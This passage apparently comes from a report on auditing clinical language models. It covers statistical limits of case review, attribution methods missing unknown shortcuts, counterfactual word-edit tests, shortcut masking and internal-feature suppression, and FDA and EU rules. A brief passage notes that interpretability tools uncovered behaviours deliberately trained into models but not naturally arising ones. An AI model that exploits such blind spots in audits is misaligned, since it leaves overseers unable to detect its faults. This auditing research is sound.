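If the words were independent, the 95% interval around 47% would run from 40% to 53%. If words in the same report had a correlation of 0.5, the 220 words would give only as much information as 73 independent ones, and the interval would run from 35% to 58%. If all five words in a report were always relevant or irrelevant together, the effective sample size would be 44 and the interval would run from 32% to 62%. Weng and colleagues report only the total, so readers can't calculate the actual correlation. The reports may also be correlated with each other, since the whole test set involved only 12 attending physicians, each with their own writing habits.

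An auditor can avoid much of this problem by scoring each report as a single unit. In the study by Pakull and colleagues, for example, reviewers marked one type of critical error 18 times, but in only 6 of the 25 documents written with the prompt that caused it. Two specialists read each document, so some of the 18 marks may refer to the same passage.

### Unknown shortcuts

If an explanation is unfaithful, reviewers may approve words that the model hardly used. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reviewer recognises a shortcut that nobody has warned them about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds.

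The researchers planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one dataset, for example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They added the shortcut to new images to check whether the models relied on it. A model counted as faulty if the added shortcut made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew which models were faulty, but someone auditing a real model would not know this in advance.

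When a faulty model received an image with the tag, attribution methods usually highlighted the tag. But they also tended to highlight it for normal models, which ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. When an image had no tag, there was nothing to highlight, so reviewing untagged images could not directly expose the model's reliance on tags. A review of clinical notes has the same limitation if none of the sampled notes contains the shortcut.

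Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. One group was warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
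|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. The ratings are slightly more favourable, because highlighted pixels and concept scores both lowered the median rating for faulty models from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for normal ones. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is hardly a rejection. Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and concept scores work only for features that the user has thought to test.

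This is an old result about images, and the participants weren't clinicians reading patient records. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year (2022), argued that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues also cite experiments on text in which how well attribution methods worked depended on the task and the shortcut. This result is a good reason to doubt that reviewers will notice unexpected shortcuts, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many they will miss.

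Later researchers have tried to depend less on a person noticing something odd. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods that search many cases for outliers, either among the explanations or among the concepts a model represents internally. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second of two sentences, and writes a small program to check texts for each one. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in statistical tests. It then rewrites texts to remove each pattern, while trying to preserve the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's output changes.

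On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by ten, so finding a shortcut in the data isn't enough to show that a model uses it. The system also misses shortcuts that a simple program can't express, such as topic or writing style. This is a serious gap for clinical notes, because a model may have learned to recognise a hospital's style.

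A method that works on faults planted in a model may not work on faults that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity. All three had helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but none helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would alter naturally arising behaviours. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

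### Sound judgements of relevance

Reviewers can see that a model has a bad reason for its prediction and still fail to act on it. In the *JAMA* experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, one biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, biased models lowered the accuracy of the 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 73%, and the heat maps didn't help them regain it.

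Those clinicians, however, were diagnosing patients, not auditing a model. A reviewer asked only whether bone density is evidence of pneumonia would probably say no. The evidence on clinicians and explanations is also generally weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%).

Small errors of judgement can noticeably change an audit's result. Suppose half of a model's top words are relevant, and a reviewer accepts 95% of those but also 30% of the irrelevant ones. The reviewer will then mark 62.5% of the words as relevant, instead of 50%. If a second reviewer wrongly accepts the same kinds of words, the two will agree closely and their agreement will not reveal the error. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their report labels, because two radiologists may share a bias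 on ambiguous cases.

### From the right words to the right answer

A model can identify the relevant words and still reach the wrong conclusion, as GPT-4o may have done when it mistook valid reporting styles for wrong-side errors.

More accurate extraction can even make the final results less accurate. Weng and colleagues found that their hand-written rules raised six more false alarms when GPT-4o extracted the body parts and sides from each report beforehand. Five of the six came from a flaw in the rules. The radiologists had legitimately mentioned the opposite side for comparison, but the rules flagged this as an error. Without GPT-4o, the rules had passed these reports only because they didn't match the plural forms of certain words, which GPT-4o converted to singulars. A reviewer who checked only the extracted words would have seen an improvement and missed the additional false alarms.

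### Stable conditions

A case review shows how reliable a model is under the conditions of the review. In other conditions, its reliability can change even if it relies on the same words. About 1% of the reports in the real test set contained a wrong-side error, and 22% of GPT-4o's alarms were correct. In a department where these errors were half as common, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct if it detected errors and flagged error-free reports at the same rates, and staff might reasonably start to ignore them.

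Other changes introduce text that the model handles differently. For example, Weng and colleagues did not try to reproduce the full variety of real reports in their synthetic test set. Real reports can have missing headings, deliberate comparisons with the other side and copied text that someone forgot to edit. An expert who reviewed only the synthetic reports could find nothing wrong with the model's focus and still learn little about how it would handle real ones.

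### What a few cases can establish

One confirmed case proves that a fault exists. If a vendor says that its model never recommends a drug unsuitable for the patient, a single such recommendation refutes the claim. The case doesn't have to come from a random sample, so the auditor can look wherever faults seem most likely.

A single faulty case is very weak evidence of how common the fault is. If one of 20 random cases has a fault, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

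A few cases can also suggest why a fault occurs, and editing the prompt can test the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model reads another's answers, flags odd ones and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error. Karvonen and colleagues describe the system's written explanations as often compelling, but they rely only on the measured effects of the edits because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

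The main purpose of case review is arguably to find faults that no metric was built to catch, rather than to estimate fault rates. An expert can do this by reading whole outputs with a structured list of error types. For example, Pakull and colleagues tested Llama with two prompts, one of which included passages from an expert-written document. Including the passages raised the median overlap between Llama's wording and that of the expert-written documents from 0.53 to 0.67, out of a maximum of 1. But specialists who didn't know which prompt had produced which document found critical errors in 10 of the 25 documents generated with the passages and 5 of the 25 generated without them.

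They also found that one reason was Llama copying content from the example into other patients' documents. It sometimes recommended a drug from the example to a patient for whom the drug was not indicated, and sometimes cited the example's clinical trials instead of the evidence for the patient's own treatment. The automatic scores measured similarity to expert writing and were not designed to detect this copying.

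The reply is convincing about discovering faults, but measuring them still requires larger samples. The difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 25 is 21% to 61%, without accounting for the choice of complex cases. Once reviewers have described a fault, developers can often write a check for it. Here, software could search every new document for drugs and trials that appear in the example but not in the patient's record, and specialists could then examine the matches.

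## Experiments and rules that a full audit adds to case review

Software can search new documents for a known fault, such as drugs copied from an example. Checking whether a model relies on certain words is harder, because a search can find the words but can't show their effect on the output. In the X-ray study, "otherwise" was one of ClinicalBERT's top words in a false alarm. To find out whether the word helps cause false alarms, an auditor has to edit it in many reports and measure how the output changes.

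### Word-edit experiments

The auditor collects reports that contain the suspect word, including ones the model handled correctly, and makes two edited copies of each. One copy lacks the suspect word. The other is a control that lacks a different word, which should be about as common and have no bearing on the decision. If f is the probability the model gives to an error, the effect of the suspect word over n reports is

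$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{\text{control}})-f(x_i^{\text{suspect}})\right]$$

Suppose removing "otherwise" lowers the probability by 0.12 on average, and removing the control word lowers it by 0.10. The effect of "otherwise" itself is then only 0.02, and most of the drop came from disturbing the sentence.

*What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) describes an early version of this test for clinical notes. The test changes one patient characteristic, such as gender, and compares a model's predictions for otherwise identical cases. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because a record shows only one of the many possible courses for a patient.

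Language models can make more complex edits but may change more than the auditor intended. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) controlled for this in testing whether an unsupported diagnosis in one AI-written note spreads to another model's summary. A generative model first rephrased a passage of the record without changing its meaning. It then added a possible diagnosis to the rephrased passage, so the two versions differed only in that diagnosis.

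Gemma-4-26B, the main model tested, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. These rates count only cases where the summary of the control version didn't mention the diagnosis. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22 of them but judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be unsupported, so planted edits also need an expert check.

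Software can catch the cruder mistakes in rewrites. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) checks that a rewrite no longer contains the words it was meant to remove and is 0.75 to 1.30 times as long as the original.

The added diagnoses caused no detectable change in the summaries' standard quality scores. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) found something similar after planting single errors in clinical notes. ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference text, barely changed, although it did change when the researchers deleted 15% of the words at random. An auditor who suspects that a model repeats unsupported diagnoses should therefore count those diagnoses directly.

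### Direction, positive controls and physicians' judgements

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested generative models that assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. They added details such as the family's housing situation to 352 real cases, one phrase at a time, and told the models to ignore these details. A phrase about stable housing changed the base Qwen2.5-7B model's answer in 18.8% of cases, and one about unstable housing or homelessness changed it in 18.2%.

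The direction of the changes shows that the kind of housing matters, even though those two rates suggest it doesn't. Nearly all the changes were towards less urgency when the phrase described stable housing, and most were towards more urgency when it described homelessness. The experiment had no neutral phrase, so we can't tell how often adding any line at all would have changed the answer. Comparing the two housing phrases with each other avoids that problem.

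Phrases about race and language changed the base model's answers in 19.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for a version that Aljohani and colleagues had fine-tuned for triage. A model could achieve a low rate by ignoring everything added to the note, so they also ran a positive control, an edit that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, and the base model did so in 85.8%.

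Some edits are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. A doctor may be slightly more worried when a patient describes the same symptoms more emotionally. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore gave original and rewritten cases to both physicians and five generative models. No physician saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's language was more colourful.

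The researchers then kept only the cases for which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over changes in tone and gender, accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. These drops are good evidence that the models react to wording that wouldn't change a typical doctor's decision. They are weaker evidence that the models are less stable than physicians, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable.

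### A second hospital and patient subgroups

An effect that an auditor finds at one hospital may be absent or larger at another, so the auditor should repeat both the edits and the accuracy test at a site that supplied no training data. Deletion alone can miss a shortcut that the model learned from the training hospital's notes. If the model learned to associate "ward 7" with pneumonia, for example, the second hospital's notes may never mention ward 7, but the auditor can insert the phrase.

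The second set of cases also has to be new to the model. Aljohani and colleagues repeated their experiment on 245 handbook-style triage vignettes, and the fine-tuned model was again among the steadiest. However, that model's training data had included 245 vignettes in the same style, and the paper doesn't rule out that they were the same ones.

Results for subgroups, such as older patients or those who need an interpreter, should include both error rates and edit effects. A word that raises the predicted risk for one group and lowers it for another can have an average effect of zero. Small subgroups need larger samples, since even 20 random cases with no faults are consistent with a fault rate of nearly 14%.

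### Masking discharge words in AuditBERT-Discharge

If the experiments confirm that a model uses a shortcut, developers can try to remove it through training. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, with a model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. They used records of 1,956 surgical stays at one American academic medical center, and the patient left the next day in 438 of them (22%).

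The notes contained phrases that revealed the team's plan, such as "likely home POD1", where POD1 means the first day after the operation. The researchers filtered notes by time but left these phrases in to see whether the model would use them.

They proceeded in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, an encoder, on the notes.
2. They calculated SHAP scores for the tokens in the training notes and averaged their sizes across notes.
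3. They selected tokens that had high scores and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge-related words, then replaced them with a mask token. In "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", for example, they masked "tomorrow".
4. They trained the same model again on the masked notes and tested it on unmasked ones.

In the first model, "discharge", "dc" and phrases about imminent release were consistently among the tokens that contributed most to predictions of next-day discharge. The masking could remove only terms on the prepared list, so any shortcut missing from the list would have stayed in the notes.

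Cho and colleagues judged the result partly by calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model gives many patients a 70% chance of going home and about 70% of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who will go home above those who won't. Halving every probability leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged but can make the calibration much worse.

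The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the patient goes home and 0.81 if the patient stays. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and how good a given score is depends on how common the event is. Predicting the overall rate π for every patient would give a score of π(1 − π), which is about 0.17 when 22% go home.

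| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score improved even though discrimination became slightly worse, which suggests the gain came from better calibration. But recall fell. Of every 100 patients who went home the next day, the first model identified 68 and the second 57. A tree-based model that used coded data, such as procedures and demographics, did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042.

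The study doesn't show that removing the discharge words caused the improvement. As Cho and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't compare it with masking random words, so masking might have helped simply by making the model less confident. They also note that another attribution method might select other words, that the mask tokens could become a signal themselves, and that a model can infer a masked word from its neighbours. Some of the masked words may have been legitimate planning language.

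The evidence that the second model relied less on these words is qualitative. A direct test would be to delete "discharge" and "dc" from the test notes and compare how much each model's probabilities change.

The way the researchers selected notes may also have created a new shortcut. For patients who left the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. The paper describes all the input as notes from the day of surgery, but the rule for longer stays would also admit later notes for patients who stayed several days. If any of these remained, the model could recognise long stays by descriptions of the second or third day.

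### Suppressing artefacts inside an encoder

Masking works on words, but some shortcuts consist of formatting or style. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) present CAST, which removes such signals from the encoder's internal vectors. They used it to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The MIMIC-IV data included 49,832 notes, fewer than 4% of them followed by a death.

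CAST first trains a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Mamalakis and colleagues used, to break the vectors at one layer into thousands of features. A language model reads the ten passages in which each feature is most active and describes what the feature stands for. It does this three times. CAST suppresses a feature only if all three descriptions classify it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification that is unrelated to mortality. For the vector h at position t, the correction is

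$$\tilde{h}_t=h_t-\sum_{j\in A}z_{t,j}\,w_j$$

where A is the set of artefact features, z is how active feature j is at that position, and w is the direction the feature adds to the vector. The researchers then fine-tuned the layers above the correction. They compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with simply deleting the visible artefacts from the text. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder at layer 11.

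| Encoder | Method | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | F1 at tuned threshold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClinicalBERT** | Fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.091 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.855 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| | CAST | 0.858 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| **Clinical-Longformer** | Fine-tuning | 0.867 | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.191 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.136 |
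| | CAST | 0.874 | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.122 |

CAST improved the AUROC in both cases, though deleting the artefacts from the text did nearly as well for ClinicalBERT. Most of Clinical-Longformer's large gain in F1 disappeared when each model used the threshold that worked best on separate validation data. None of the eight changes in tuned F1 that Mu and Chen tested was a statistically significant improvement.

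CAST usually improved calibration, as the study concludes, but all the models remained badly calibrated. Giving every patient the test set's 3.6% death rate would produce a Brier score of 0.035, better than any model in the study. The models probably did worse because training gave deaths much more weight than survivals, which pushes up the predicted risks. The models can still rank patients, but a hospital shouldn't read their outputs as probabilities without recalibrating them.

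Mu and Chen included the kind of control that AuditBERT-Discharge lacked. In ClinicalBERT, they blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefacts improved performance and blocking the mortality-related features reduced it, so the benefit didn't come from blocking features in general.

The feature labels are less reliable, because no clinician checked them. The paper lists a feature called "COPD exacerbation" among the plausible signs of higher risk, but the feature's example passage in the appendix mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads more like advice on when to return to hospital. The appendix also shows that a feature for a soft abdomen, a normal finding, pushes predictions towards death more strongly than the feature for palliative care. An auditor should examine the full ranking and the example passages,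 not only the labels that make sense.

### Clinical concept centers in generative models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) changed the internal vectors of 11 open generative models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They grouped MIMIC-IV discharge summaries by the ICD chapter of the main diagnosis, such as diseases of the respiratory system. For each chapter, they subtracted the average feature activity in all other notes from the average in that chapter's notes. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space a concept center.

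They then asked each model to choose the right chapter from 17 options and added the correct chapter's direction to its internal vector just before it answered. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models, the increase was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. Random directions of the same size generally had a smaller effect, but they did as well in one Gemma model and slightly better in another. The claim that all 11 models causally use these centers is therefore too strong.

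The task also had flaws. The summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often copy the answer. The published prompt also pairs many chapters with the wrong codes. For instance, it gives circulatory diseases the codes 460–519, which are for respiratory diseases. If the models received this prompt, some of the effect may come from how they resolved the contradictory options.

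Adding the correct direction throughout produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases when three models generated free-text diagnoses. The researchers chose that direction from the patient's true diagnosis. They argue that a hospital would often know the relevant specialty in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a specialist clinic but not for an emergency department.

They also asked a surgical resident and a medical student to compare pairs of answers about musculoskeletal problems. The two preferred the answer with the more active concept center 55.7% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This rate rose to 76% in the quarter of comparisons where activity differed most.

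These experiments show that a direction can influence an answer when someone adds it. They don't identify which words in a patient's note normally activate it, so an auditor would still need to edit the note's words. CAST and concept centers also require access to a model's internals, so auditors can't use them on closed models such as GPT-4o.

### Additional checks for encoders

Turning an encoder's score into a decision requires a threshold, such as flagging every report that scores above 0.5. The auditor should choose the threshold on validation data and report precision and recall at that threshold. As the results for Clinical-Longformer show, comparing two models at 0.5 can make one look much better when they differ mainly in how high their scores are.

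The auditor should plot predicted against actual rates, compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast, and repeat both checks at each hospital. A model trained where 22% of patients go home the next day will probably predict too many early discharges where only 10% do.

Truncation can distort both the predictions and the results of word edits. AuditBERT-Discharge, for example, accepted at most 512 tokens. The auditor should count how many notes exceed the limit and check whether errors are more common among them. If the auditor deletes ten tokens from a 700-token note and then cuts it to 512, ten tokens that would otherwise have been cut enter at the end, and they may cause the change in output. Cutting the note before deleting tokens avoids this.

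### Additional checks for generative models

A generative model may give different answers to the same note, so the auditor has to measure this variation before attributing a changed answer to an edit. Aljohani and colleagues ran each model five times on the unedited cases, with settings meant to remove randomness. Most models gave identical answers, but MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers excluded it from the rest of the study. If a hospital will use a model with random sampling switched on, the auditor should test it that way.

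The auditor should also repeat the audit with several reasonable prompts, because a fault may depend on one phrase in the instructions. One should be the exact prompt the hospital plans to use, with any worked examples.

For free text, someone has to check each statement against the record. ClinTrace and quote checks can point to a supporting passage, but a clinician should still confirm a sample. To find omissions, the clinician can first list the facts that a summary must contain, then read the model's version.

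Clinicians' corrections of AI drafts are another source of evidence. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates corrections of factual errors from additions of missing information, removals of unneeded detail and changes that make wording more specific. It estimates that more than 45% of 30,000 notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit. This estimate is quite uncertain because it was calculated by multiplying the 57% of notes that software flagged by the 80% that proved correct in a manual review of 20. Still, an auditor shouldn't count every addition as an omission by the model, because the model may never have received the information.

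A hospital should save its test cases, edits and prompts, record the exact model version, and repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model, because results can vary widely between models. When Liu and colleagues gave five other models the same kind of edited records, the share of summaries that repeated a related diagnosis ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%.

### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets four criteria in federal law. A program that analyses an X-ray image fails the first criterion and remains a device, while one that reads only the radiologist's report can pass it but must also meet the other three.

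The fourth criterion is the closest to an audit of words, because the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and required inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out problems such as missing data.

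FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. Highlighted words might help show this, but the recommendations don't include attribution scores or deletion tests. The guidance mentions AI techniques only as one example of an approach that developers should describe, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address. Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and other FDA rules determine what evidence its maker must provide.

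The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

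Neither article requires evidence of which words a model uses. A vendor could meet a duty to explain outputs by highlighting words, even if nobody has tested whether the model relied on them. A hospital that wants results from deletion tests or control edits should therefore ask for them in its contract or run the experiments itself.
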